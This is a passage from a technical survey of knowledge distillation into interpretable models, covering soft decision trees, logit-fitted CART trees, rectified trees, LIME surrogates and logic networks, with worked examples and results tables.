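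This appears to conflict with *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), which lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE. Its main evidence is an experiment in which people identified outliers more successfully with t-SNE and its newer relative UMAP than with other methods. Both findings can be true, because a plot may show that a point is outside a cluster without showing how extreme it is. But for soft labels, Xu and colleagues' poor rating of t-SNE on probabilities is closer to the view of Bergam and colleagues.

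There is no such disagreement about distances between clusters. Jeon and colleagues class t-SNE and UMAP as unsuitable for judging how far apart clusters are or how well classes separate, and they note that people often judge class separation when using these plots to explain a trained model. Of the 136 visual analysis papers they reviewed, 75 used t-SNE, and it was the technique researchers most often applied to unsuitable tasks. This pattern persisted after well-known warnings had appeared. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) likewise found that researchers often interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them.

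The proofs about t-SNE do not apply to DarkSight because it does not use neighbour probabilities. The distances between a dot and the class centres also have a stated meaning, since the student's formula converts the dot's position into probabilities. The distance between two clusters, however, matters only through its effect on the dots, and two dimensions cannot show every relation among ten classes. At most three centres on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, so some classes will look more alike than others even when the teacher treats them all the same.

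### Maps of decision regions

DarkSight and t-SNE plot inputs as dots and leave the space between them blank. A decision boundary map colours the whole plane by predicted class. The usual method is to place the data on a plane, work out what input would belong at each pixel, and run the classifier on that input to get its label. *ShapDBM* (2026) draws these maps in a space of Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, so it includes some of the feature information that DarkSight lacks. Work on decision boundary maps goes back at least to 2019 and includes *DeepView* (2020), a method by Schulz, Hinder and Hammer for the boundaries of deep networks. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines supervised and unsupervised mapping for the same purpose and applies it to problems in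 chemistry.

A fully coloured map may describe inputs that never occur, and it covers very little of the space of possible inputs, even though it looks more complete than a scatter plot. If neighbouring pixels on the map correspond to similar inputs, the whole map corresponds to a thin, curved sheet in the input space, which has thousands of dimensions for even a small photograph. The map doesn't show how the classifier behaves away from that sheet.

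*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) maps predictions on a flat plane chosen around a single image. One axis is the direction in pixel space that raises the network's loss fastest, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and the other is perpendicular to it. The network classifies 1,681 altered versions of the image, arranged in a 41 by 41 grid, and the colours show how far the image can change in each direction before its label changes. Distances on the map measure exactly how much the pixels change, but each map explains the network's behaviour around only one image.

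## How is a network distilled into a soft decision tree?

Unlike a map of soft labels, a decision tree can show which features of an input led to a prediction, because it works on the original input. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained such trees on a network's soft labels. Their trees are soft, meaning every node sends every input down both branches, with a probability for each.

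The network is distilled into a tree because its hidden layers are hard to describe. The effect of one hidden unit depends on all the others in its layer, and a network may rely on a very large number of weak regularities, some of them present only by chance in the training set. A tree reaches its answer through a short series of decisions, each based directly on the input. However, trees usually generalise less well than networks, since the nodes near the bottom receive few training examples and overfit. The network can help as a teacher by labelling extra data, if there is any, and by supplying soft labels.

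### How an input passes through the tree

The designer chooses the depth of the tree before training. A tree of depth $D$ has $2^D - 1$ inner nodes and $2^D$ leaves. Inner node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, which is a list of weights with one weight per input feature, and a bias $b_i$. The node sends an input $x$ to the right with probability

$$r_i(x) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

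and to the left with probability $1 - r_i(x)$. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. The number $\gamma$ is an inverse temperature, and higher values push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Frosst and Hinton added it to prevent very soft decisions.

The node tests a weighted sum of all the features instead of a single feature, so the boundary between left and right can run through the input space at any angle. Trees with such boundaries are called oblique.

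The path probability $P_\ell(x)$ of a leaf $\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities along the path from the root to $\ell$. Each leaf holds a list of class probabilities $Q_\ell$, computed by a softmax from one learned number per class. After training, a leaf gives the same list for every input, which is why Frosst and Hinton call the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots". The design comes from the hierarchical mixture of experts, which Jordan and Jacobs introduced in 1994.

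A soft decision tree can make a prediction in two ways. It can use the probabilities at the leaf with the highest path probability, so that the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf. It can also average the probabilities at all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. Averaging was slightly more accurate in the experiments, but it brings every filter in the tree into the explanation, so Frosst and Hinton used the single leaf.

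### The loss, with a one-split tree worked by hand

Frosst and Hinton trained all the filters, biases and leaves together by gradient descent on small batches of inputs, instead of fixing one split at a time. The loss measures how badly each leaf matches the target probabilities $t_k$, and weights each leaf by its path probability:

$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P_\ell(x) \sum_k t_k \log Q_{\ell k}$$

Suppose a tree has one inner node and two leaves, and an input has two features, $x = (0.9, 0.4)$. The filter is $(3, -2)$, the bias is −0.9 and $\gamma$ is 1. The node computes $2.7 - 0.8 - 0.9 = 1.0$, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73. The target is the soft label of the cat photograph at temperature 3.

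| | cat | dog | car | Path probability | Cross-entropy with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | | |
| Right leaf | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Left leaf | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2.12 |

The loss is $0.73 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 2.12$, or about 1.20. It cannot fall below 0.83, the entropy of the target. A tree reaches that minimum only if every leaf that receives the photograph matches the photograph's soft label exactly.

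Writing $H_R$ and $H_L$ for the two cross-entropies, the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \gamma\, r(1-r)\,(H_R - H_L)\,x$$

The right leaf fits this photograph better, so the difference is negative and gradient descent moves the filter in the direction of $x$. With a step size of 1, the filter becomes (3.22, −1.90), the bias becomes −0.65, and the probability of going right rises from 0.73 to 0.82.

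The leaves change in the same step. Setting their gradient to zero shows where they settle if the filters stay fixed:

$$Q_{\ell k} = \frac{\sum_x P_\ell(x)\, t_k(x)}{\sum_x P_\ell(x)}$$

A trained leaf therefore holds the average target of all inputs, weighted by each input's probability of reaching that leaf. This makes leaves easy to interpret, but soft routing blurs them. At first, the cat photograph reaches the left leaf with probability 27%, which pulls that leaf's probabilities away from car. Raising $\gamma$ to 3 would reduce the 27% to 5%.

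### An error in the printed formula

The paper's text describes the loss above, but its printed formula has an extra logarithm:

$$L(x) = -\log\Big(\sum_\ell P_\ell(x) \sum_k t_k \log Q_{\ell k}\Big)$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and path probabilities and targets are never negative, so the sum in the large brackets cannot be positive. In the example it is −1.20, which has no real logarithm. Removing the outer logarithm corrects the formula and gives the path-weighted cross-entropy that the text describes. Reversing the sign inside the brackets instead would make the loss fall as the leaves' predictions got worse.

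Public implementations have found other ways around the problem. *Cascading Decision Tree*, the code of Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), first averages the leaves and then takes the logarithm. Their code trains on hard labels, but the same loss for a soft label would be

$$L_{\text{avg}}(x) = -\sum_k t_k \log \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\, Q_{\ell k}$$

In the example this is 0.94. It can never exceed the path-weighted version, because one leaf can make up for the errors of another. That suits a tree that predicts by averaging. The code can also predict from the single most probable leaf, but then the tree is trained on its averaged output and evaluated on a single leaf's. A TensorFlow version by benoitdescamps takes the logarithm of a positive sum at each leaf, and its leaves compute their probabilities from the input instead of keeping them fixed. Results from different implementations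 are therefore not strictly comparable. For a tree that people will read one path at a time, the path-weighted loss seems better, because it requires every leaf to be a good prediction by itself.

### Keeping both branches in use

The factor $r(1-r)$ in the gradient causes trouble in training. It is 0.25 when a node is undecided and about 0.001 when the node sends an input right with probability 0.999. If a node sends almost everything one way early in training, its filter nearly stops changing and the other half of its subtree goes to waste. Frosst and Hinton found that their trees got stuck in this way, and they added a penalty for unbalanced nodes. It uses the average share of inputs that a node sends right, counting each input by its probability $P_i(x)$ of reaching the node:

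$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_x P_i(x)\, r_i(x)}{\sum_x P_i(x)}$$

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\log \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha_i)\Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A node that splits its inputs equally adds a penalty of $0.69\lambda$, a 90–10 split adds $1.20\lambda$, and a 99–1 split adds $2.31\lambda$. The penalty depends only on a node's average split across inputs, so the node can still send each input firmly to one side.

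An equal division makes less sense lower in the tree. A node just above the leaves may have only two classes to separate, and if one is much more common than the other, an equal division would misplace some inputs. Frosst and Hinton therefore made the penalty proportional to $2^{-d}$ for a node at depth $d$. In a tree of depth 8, the lowest inner nodes have a penalty 1/128 as strong as the root's.

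The averages also become unreliable near the bottom. With a batch of 128 inputs, each of the lowest inner nodes in that tree receives the equivalent of one input on average. Frosst and Hinton replaced the batch average with a running average over earlier batches, whose time window grows exponentially with depth. Accuracy was much better with both changes.

### The results from 2017

Frosst and Hinton tested their method on three small data sets. Connect4 contains positions from the board game, each labelled with the game's final result, either a win for one of the players or a tie. Letter contains simple numerical attributes of printed capital letters.

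| Data | Tree depth | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with soft targets | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, these figures correspond to 555 errors for the ordinary soft tree, 324 for the distilled tree and 79 for the network. Distillation closed about half of the gap between the ordinary tree and the network. On Letter it closed only a sixth. The distilled Letter tree was still wrong on 19% of inputs, compared with 4% for the network, so it is a poor description of the network. On Connect4, an earlier method for training whole trees by gradient descent reached 76.50% accuracy at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20, so soft trees did better there even without a teacher.

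The MNIST targets were a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, in proportions that the paper doesn't give. Including the true labels is reasonable if the aim is an accurate tree, but it is a drawback for a surrogate, because on digits that the network gets wrong, training on the true label makes the tree less faithful to the network. The paper reports the tree's accuracy but not how often it agrees with the network. It also lacks a control with uninformative soft targets, such as the uniform probabilities that Mason-Williams and colleagues later used, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dark knowledge and how much from softer targets in general.

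Two independent versions of the MNIST experiment support parts of the result. *distill nn tree* used trees of depth 4 and reports 80.88% accuracy with hard labels and 90.71% with soft labels from a network with 99.29% accuracy. xuyxu's *Soft Decision Tree* reached 94.15% with one more level, apparently without a teacher. Having only sixteen leaves probably does not fully explain the low 80.88%. *distill nn tree* did not search exhaustively for good training settings, and soft labels may have made up for poor ones. xuyxu's tree of depth 7 reached 94.38%, close to Frosst and Hinton's figure for true labels but hardly better than the tree of depth 5, so extra depth alone did not close the gap.

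### Reading the tree as a picture

A filter has one weight for each of the 28 by 28 pixels in an MNIST image, so it can be drawn as an image of the same size. Frosst and Hinton drew a tree of depth 4 with the filter shown at each of its 15 inner nodes and the class probabilities at each of its 16 leaves. They also labelled each branch with the digits still likely at that point.

The rightmost inner node in their drawing has only two likely digits left, 3 and 8. Its filter responds to ink in the two areas where extra strokes would join the ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8. A person can check this against a particular digit by eye. The filter makes sense only because of its position in the tree, since ink in those areas would do little to distinguish a 1 from a 7.

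On Connect4, the filter at the root separated positions with pieces on the edges of the board from positions with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton concluded that the game has two subtypes, which progress differently enough that separating them first helps the tree. The balance penalty may also have favoured this split, because it is strongest at the root and rewards any question that divides the positions about equally. A question about a rarer but more decisive pattern would have been at a disadvantage. One could test whether the split matters to the network by training trees with weaker penalties and checking whether it stays at the root.

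Such readings also depend on the kind of data. Frosst and Hinton say they focused on spatial inputs for visualisation. In the Letter dataset, a filter is a list of weights on numerical attributes, so drawing it as an image would reveal nothing.

### Is the full tree easy to read?

The drawn tree had a depth of 4, but the 96.76% accuracy comes from a tree of depth 8. The larger tree has 255 filters with 784 weights each, or 199,920 weights in all, which is too many to study one by one. Drawing the filters as images helps, but a reader would still need to interpret 255 images and remember how they fit together.

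Explaining one prediction is more manageable because the path to a single leaf passes only eight filters, with 6,272 weights in total. Frosst and Hinton's claim that such a tree is easy to explain is mainly about single predictions, and it is plausible for those. The full tree is much less convincing as a global explanation. Its first two or three levels may give a useful overview, but they leave out most of what makes the tree accurate.

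Even a single path can mislead, because the most probable leaf may not be very probable. If an input takes the likelier branch with probability 0.9 at each of eight nodes, its path probability is only 0.43. The remaining 0.57 belongs to leaves that the explanation omits.

The most probable leaf may even be on the less likely side of the root. Suppose the root sends an input right with probability 0.55 and the next node on the right splits evenly, so each leaf on that side gets 0.275. If the node on the left sends the input to one of its leaves with probability 0.95, that leaf gets $0.45 \times 0.95$, or about 0.43, and supplies the prediction. The explanation then has to show the input going left at the root, although the root's filter gave right the higher probability. A higher inverse temperature makes such cases rarer.

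Individual filters can also be misleading. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so if a pixel is zero in every training image, as in the corners of MNIST, the loss never changes its weight. Unless training includes a term that shrinks unused weights, their random starting values remain visible in the filter's image and can look like structure.

### Sparser and harder trees

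Later researchers have tried to make the nodes simpler. *POETREE* (2022) uses soft trees to represent how people make decisions, with medicine as a motivating case. It penalises the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularisation), which encourages filters with many zeros, so that a node depends on a few measurements rather than all of them. Ding and colleagues offer a similar penalty in their code. They also developed a cascading tree, in which one soft tree chooses a small set of weighted feature combinations for each input and a second tree uses them to make its decisions. *SONGs Self Organizing Neural Graphs* (2023) replaces the fixed tree with a decision graph whose structure is learned.

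Another approach is to train a soft tree and then turn it into a hard one, in which each input follows one path. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) calls this freezing. To plan the upkeep of bridges, it trains a soft tree with a low sigmoid temperature, such as 0.01 (an inverse temperature of 100), and converts it into a hard oblique tree with the same depth and number of nodes. At that temperature almost every decision is close to 0 or 1, so freezing should change few predictions. But every node still uses a weighted sum of features, so a tree for MNIST would still have 784 weights per filter.

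Ding and colleagues simplify much more. Their code raises the inverse temperature to 100, keeps only the largest weight in each filter and rescales the bias to match. The filter in the worked example, $(3, -2)$ with a bias of −0.9, becomes a test of whether the first feature is above 0.3. This is as readable as a node in an ordinary tree, but it sends some inputs down a different branch. For the input (0.5, 0.9), the full filter gives −1.2 and sends it left, while the simplified node sends it right. If a filter used hundreds of pixels of similar importance, keeping only one would discard nearly everything the filter had learned.

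A better soft tree does not always give a better hard tree. *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* studied this for regression, where a tree predicts a number instead of a class, and hardened each tree by using only the most probable leaf. In one run, the soft tree's loss generally declined, while the corresponding hard tree's loss rose around the 20,000th training step and then fell sharply around the 30,000th. Some soft trees with slightly worse losses hardened into much better hard trees. The results were also very sensitive to the starting values and the learning rate. Frosst and Hinton also used only the most probable leaf for their predictions, so the same mismatch could affect classification trees like theirs, although the experiments did not test this. A simple precaution is to measure the hardened tree during training and keep the version that performs best when hardened. Mao and colleagues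 (2025), in *Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation*, avoid the soft approximation by reformulating the hard tree itself so that gradient methods can train it.

### Neural decision trees inside LIME

Frosst and Hinton presented their tree partly as an alternative to LIME, a popular local method. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple, usually linear, surrogate to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Frosst and Hinton objected that LIME needs a new surrogate for every area of interest, whereas one tree covers all inputs.

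*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) combines the two ideas by using a tree as LIME's surrogate. The method fits an ordinary tree to the altered copies and converts it into an equivalent small neural network. The first layer has one unit for each split, the second has one for each leaf, and the output layer adds up the leaf values. The method then replaces each abrupt threshold with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $\gamma$ again controls how sharp the decisions are. Finally, it trains the whole network by gradient descent to match the model being explained. In an example with two features from a wine data set, smoothing the thresholds without further training badly distorted the tree's decision regions, and training restored them.

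Unlike Frosst and Hinton's tree, this one starts from the splits of an ordinary tree and describes one neighbourhood at a time. The experiments used eight tabular datasets and a network with four hidden layers. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. They measured stability by repeating the explanation with new random copies and comparing the resulting lists of feature weights, where a score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The table includes GLIME, an earlier variant that keeps the linear surrogate but samples the neighbourhood differently.

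| Data | Linear LIME, fidelity | Ordinary tree, fidelity | Neural tree, fidelity | GLIME, fidelity | Neural tree, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 | 0.931 |
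| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 | 0.990 |

The neural tree was more faithful than the ordinary tree on all eight data sets, which is good evidence that smooth splits and joint training help. It also beat the linear LIME surrogate on seven. On the eighth, Ames Housing, the linear surrogate and all ten other LIME variants in the comparison did better. The linear surrogate's score of 0.865 there suggests that the network was nearly linear around most of the houses, and a linear model can fit that behaviour more easily than a tree can.

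Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals, is the closest comparison to the MNIST experiments. The neural tree had the best fidelity on Digits, but it still missed more than 40% of the variation in the network's outputs, even close to a single input. Its stability was the lowest in the study, at 0.816 compared with 0.980 for linear LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the lower stability to the tree's greater expressive power and suggest that varied explanations raise the chance of finding the most faithful one. But one run gives only one of these explanations, so a user would have to run the method several times to find out which feature weights depend on the random sample.

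## What do soft labels add when the student is an ordinary decision tree?

An ordinary decision tree tests only one feature at each node, which makes it easier to read than a soft tree. But the standard algorithms for growing one expect a single class label per input and do not use gradient descent, so they cannot minimise a distillation loss in the usual way. To avoid this problem, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, treated classification as regression, so that the tree predicts the network's logits instead of a class.

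### Fitting a tree to logits

Liu and colleagues pass the training inputs through the trained network and record its logits. They then use CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, to grow a single tree that predicts all the logits from the original features. On MNIST, each leaf therefore predicts ten logits, one per digit. Growing a separate tree for each class would give a reader ten trees to study. Liu and colleagues also expected a single tree to do better because it takes account of how the logits vary together.

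CART needs a measure of how much the inputs in a node differ, known as the node's impurity. For $M$ inputs with logits $z_i$ and average logits $\bar z$, the impurity is the average squared distance from the average:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \|z_i - \bar z\|^2$$

For every available question, CART computes the impurity of the two resulting branches and weights each by its share of the inputs:

$$f = \frac{M_{\text{left}}}{M}\, I_{\text{left}} + \frac{M_{\text{right}}}{M}\, I_{\text{right}}$$

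At each node, the algorithm picks the question with the lowest $f$. It stops splitting at the maximum depth or when there is nothing left to separate. A leaf predicts the average logits $\bar z$ of its training inputs, and a softmax at temperature 1 turns them into probabilities.

Liu and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because very small probabilities have almost no influence on training. But a tree trained on raw logits may separate inputs whose soft labels are identical, such as one with logits 8, 4 and 0 and another with logits 18, 14 and 10. Subtracting each input's average logit before growing the tree would prevent this.

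### A node in which every digit is a 7

Suppose there are only three classes, 1, 2 and 7, and four digits reach a node. The teacher labels all four 7, but two look a little like a 1 and two a little like a 2.

| Digit | Logit for 7 | Logit for 1 | Logit for 2 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A tree grown on hard labels stops here because the node contains only one class, but a tree grown on logits can continue. The average logits are 8, 2 and 2, and each digit's squared distance from them is $0 + 4 + 4 = 8$, so the node's impurity, which is the mean of these distances, is also 8. If some pixel near the bottom of the image has ink in C and D but not in A and B, splitting on that pixel lowers the impurity to 0.

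The extra split shows what makes one of the network's 7s resemble a 2. It also corrects the leaf's confidence. The teacher gives each of these digits a probability of 0.982 for class 7, but averaging their logits gives 8, 2 and 2, which correspond to a probability of 0.995. Without the split, the leaf would therefore be more confident than the teacher is about any digit in it. After the split, both leaves match the teacher exactly.

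However, both leaves still predict 7, so the split doesn't improve accuracy or agreement. This matters when depth is limited. Suppose the tree can make only one more split, and the logits for D are instead 5, 0 and 6, so the teacher narrowly labels it a 2. One question separates A and B from C and D, and another separates D from the rest. The impurity is 1.6 after the first split and 5.3 after the second, so the logit tree chooses the first. Both leaves then predict 7, and the tree disagrees with the teacher about D. A tree grown on the teacher's hard labels would choose the second question and agree with the teacher on all four digits.

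Fitting the tree to probabilities at temperature 1 goes to the other extreme. With the original logits, separating the two kinds of 7 lowers the squared error on probabilities by only 0.00016. Separating 7s with logits 8, 4 and 0 from an equal number of 1s with logits 4, 8 and 0 lowers it by 0.46, about 3,000 times as much. When the tree is fitted to logits, the two splits lower the squared error equally. A temperature above 1 would give a result between these extremes, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding one in future work.

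### The gains at each depth

The MNIST teacher was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and the Connect-4 teacher was a plain network with three hidden layers. Liu and colleagues tried two standard impurity measures for the trees trained without distillation. The table gives the better result at each limited depth. For trees with no depth limit, they report results for only one of these measures, the Gini index.

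| Maximum depth | MNIST, true labels | MNIST, logits | Connect-4, true labels | Connect-4, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.49% | 71.19% | 68.35% | 69.43% |
| 7 | 75.34% | 76.85% | 69.19% | 69.99% |
| 8 | 80.07% | 81.25% | 67.50% | 70.70% |
| 9 | 83.04% | 85.12% | 69.74% | 72.30% |
| 10 | 84.50% | 86.55% | 70.44% | 73.42% |
| No limit | 87.4% | 88.28% | 77.57% | 79.06% |

The logit tree was more accurate every time, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. The paper's summary gives a range of 1% to 5%, but gains above 3.2 points appear only against the weaker of the two plain trees. The students were still far less accurate than their teachers. The MNIST network classified 99.25% of the test digits correctly, and at depth 10 distillation closed about a seventh of the gap between the plain tree and the network. On Connect-4, always answering "win" would be right 65.8% of the time. The depth-10 tree improved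 on that by 7.6 points with logits and 4.6 without, while the network improved on it by 20.8.

The type of tree matters much more here than the type of label. At depth 8, Frosst and Hinton's soft tree reached 96.76% on MNIST, while the logit tree reached 81.25%. Each split in the logit tree tests only one pixel, which gives very little information about the image.

With no depth limit, the gain shrank to 0.9 points on MNIST and 1.5 on Connect-4. Liu and colleagues say the plain trees had to grow much deeper to catch up, but they give no depths or leaf counts. A fully grown logit tree should in fact have more leaves than a plain one. A plain tree stops splitting a node once it contains a single class, but a logit tree can keep splitting until each leaf holds a single training input, since two inputs are unlikely to have identical logits.

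The comparison also changes two things at once. The plain trees learned from the true labels and the students from the teacher's logits, so the gain could come from the extra detail in the logits or just from replacing the true labels with the teacher's predicted labels. The paper also reports only accuracy, not how often a tree and its network agree.

### Soft labels inside the splitting rule

A tree can also use soft labels and remain a classification tree. *Rectified Decision Trees* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) changes how a classification tree measures impurity, and a 2020 paper of the same title (Li, Bai and colleagues) extends the analysis. A standard tree computes impurity from the share $p_k$ of a node's inputs that belongs to each class $k$, using a measure such as the Gini index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. A rectified tree replaces these shares with the average soft label of the node's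 inputs.

With the Gini index, this turns out to be nearly the same method as regression. For soft labels $y_i$ with average $p$, the squared error in a node is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|y_i - p\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|y_i\|^2 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

When CART averages this over the two branches of a split, the first term on the right is the same for every split. The rest differs from the Gini index only by a constant, so both measures rank the splits identically. A rectified tree therefore chooses the same splits as a regression tree fitted to the same probabilities.

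Li and colleagues' tree differs mainly in its stopping rule. Two soft labels are almost never identical, so the tree stops splitting a node when all its inputs have the same top class. It would turn the node full of 7s into a leaf. This avoids the splits that a logit tree makes to separate inputs by their runner-up classes, but it also loses the distinction between the two kinds of 7.

Li and colleagues argue that soft labels help because they make impurity more precise. A node with five inputs and two classes can have only six different class shares under hard labels, so many candidate splits look equally good. Soft labels can break such ties. They also mix the true label into each target with a weight $\alpha$, in case the teacher is wrong. The main experiments used ensembles of trees as teachers. These are the results with a random forest of 100 trees:

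| Data | Classes | Plain tree | Rectified tree | Best $\alpha$ (average) | Nodes, plain | Nodes, rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 81.86% | 86.18% | 0.01 | 7,869 | 2,286 |
| CRX | 2 | 80.51% | 85.46% | 0 | 103 | 48 |
| EEG | 2 | 82.88% | 83.02% | 0.24 | 1,858 | 1,948 |
| Bank | 2 | 87.60% | 90.11% | 0.06 | 4,302 | 1,678 |
| German | 2 | 68.37% | 73.40% | 0.07 | 227 | 140 |
| CMC | 3 | 48.31% | 55.05% | 0 | 630 | 202 |
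| Connect-4 | 3 | 71.73% | 76.69% | 0.30 | 18,152 | 8,813 |
| Land-cover | 9 | 76.55% | 77.59% | 0.54 | 85 | 43 |
| Letter | 26 | 85.65% | 86.01% | 0.90 | 2,752 | 2,464 |
| ISOLET | 26 | 79.83% | 81.40% | 0.57 | 707 | 464 |

Soft labels helped more on data sets with few classes. The average gain was about four points on the seven data sets with two or three classes and one point on the other three, where the best targets also contained far more of the true label. If the benefit came from learning which classes resemble one another, the gain should have been largest with many classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so a soft label shows only how confident the teacher is.

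The teacher more likely helps by removing noise. When similar inputs have different true labels, a plain tree keeps splitting to separate them, while a teacher tends to give them similar predictions. That would also explain why most of the rectified trees were smaller. Li and colleagues did not prune any of the trees, and ordinary pruning might have brought some of the same benefits without a teacher. They chose $\alpha$ by trying eleven values but mention no separate validation data. Since $\alpha = 1$ gives the plain tree, choosing $\alpha$ on the test data would have favoured their method.

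With neural teachers on MNIST, the rectified trees reached 88.21% to 88.57% accuracy, compared with 87.55% for a plain tree. The smallest still had 5,173 nodes, and so more than 2,500 leaves, which is too many for anyone to read as a whole.

The soft labels that Bai and colleagues produced from the forests are also awkward for explanation. They trained a teacher on four fifths of the data, used it to label the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every input had five labels to average. This avoids the overconfident predictions that models make on their own training data, but the resulting tree describes 25 retrained teachers. Explaining one particular network requires that network's own outputs. For MNIST, they avoided this problem by using a single network's outputs at temperature 4.

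### A less favourable test of logits

Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022) compared several kinds of target on the same data in *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*. They worked for the French bank BPCE, where regulation and slow production systems favour small trees. Their teachers were plain neural networks, and they averaged their results over ten runs. For Adult, a two-class income prediction problem, they report the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

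| Data | Depth | True labels | Logits | Probabilities | Mixed labels | ProfWeight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (accuracy) | 4 | 62.96% | 60.12% | 62.98% | 62.96% | 62.98% |
| MNIST (accuracy) | 10 | 84.68% | 84.25% | 84.61% | 84.61% | 85.00% |
| Connect-4 (accuracy) | 4 | 67.11% | 66.27% | 66.86% | 69.17% | 69.39% |
| Connect-4 (accuracy) | 10 | 70.90% | 71.35% | 71.47% | 73.77% | 74.06% |
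| Adult (F1) | 4 | 61.03% | 62.49% | 64.28% | 63.59% | 62.16% |
| Adult (F1) | 10 | 65.97% | 67.03% | 67.74% | 66.82% | 66.91% |

Logits did much worse here than in the 2018 study. On MNIST, they beat the true labels at only two of the nine depths. On Connect-4, they did worse than the true labels at depths 4 to 6 and better by less than a point in deeper trees. The losses in the shallowest trees would make sense if logit trees use some of their few splits on differences that don't change the predicted class.

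Differences between the teachers may explain part of the disagreement. Biehler and colleagues' teachers were 97.13% accurate on MNIST and 81.5% on Connect-4, and Liu and colleagues' were more accurate on both. Biehler and colleagues also required at least 20 or 40 training inputs in every leaf. Their MNIST averages may be less reliable than they look, because nearly all the printed standard deviations are 0.0, which would be strange if the ten runs had used different data.

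Training the tree on the teacher's probabilities instead of hard labels made almost no difference on MNIST. Biehler and colleagues point out that when a teacher is very accurate and confident, its soft labels look like hard ones and distillation loses its purpose. Raising the temperature to 5 helped at some tree depths and hurt at others.

The best method on Connect-4, ProfWeight, used no soft labels. It keeps the true labels but gives more weight to training inputs that are easy for the teacher, as measured by how well simple classifiers predict the label from the network's hidden layers. Another method, probability shift, swaps the probabilities of the true class and the predicted class whenever the teacher is wrong. It worked well on Adult, but it would be a poor choice for a surrogate because it removes the teacher's mistakes.

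The largest gain came from the bank's own data on card fraud, a set of just over a million transactions of which 0.07% were fraudulent. On a version of F1 that accounts for the money at stake, a plain tree of depth 10 scored 0.251, a tree of the same depth trained on soft labels scored 0.408, and the network scored 0.412. At depth 4, however, a plain tree trained with extra copies of the fraudulent cases scored 0.398, close to the 0.404 of a tree trained on soft labels. Fraud detection has only two classes, so the gain could not have come from information about which classes are similar. Instead, the network's graded estimates of risk seem to have kept the deeper trees from overfitting to a few hundred frauds.

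### Soft labels for logic networks

In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) used soft labels to train another kind of readable student, made of layers of logical operations. The first layer compares each continuous feature with a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer. The next layers combine two answers at a time with operations such as AND and OR, and the last layer adds up the evidence for each class. One of their students, for hepatitis C, uses four of the twelve measurements and classifies an example patient as diseased by a count of eight to seven.

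During training, the operations and connections are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them. Suh and Jha alternated between adjusting the operations and adjusting the connections, using Hinton and colleagues' loss, which combines soft and true labels. They tested four variants on 20 tabular data sets, measuring accuracy averaged over classes. The biggest improvement was on Liver, from 59.38% to 74.93%, but it came from a variant with a single random seed, and the other three reached at most 64.02%. On Stroke, every variant did worse than the ordinary logic network.

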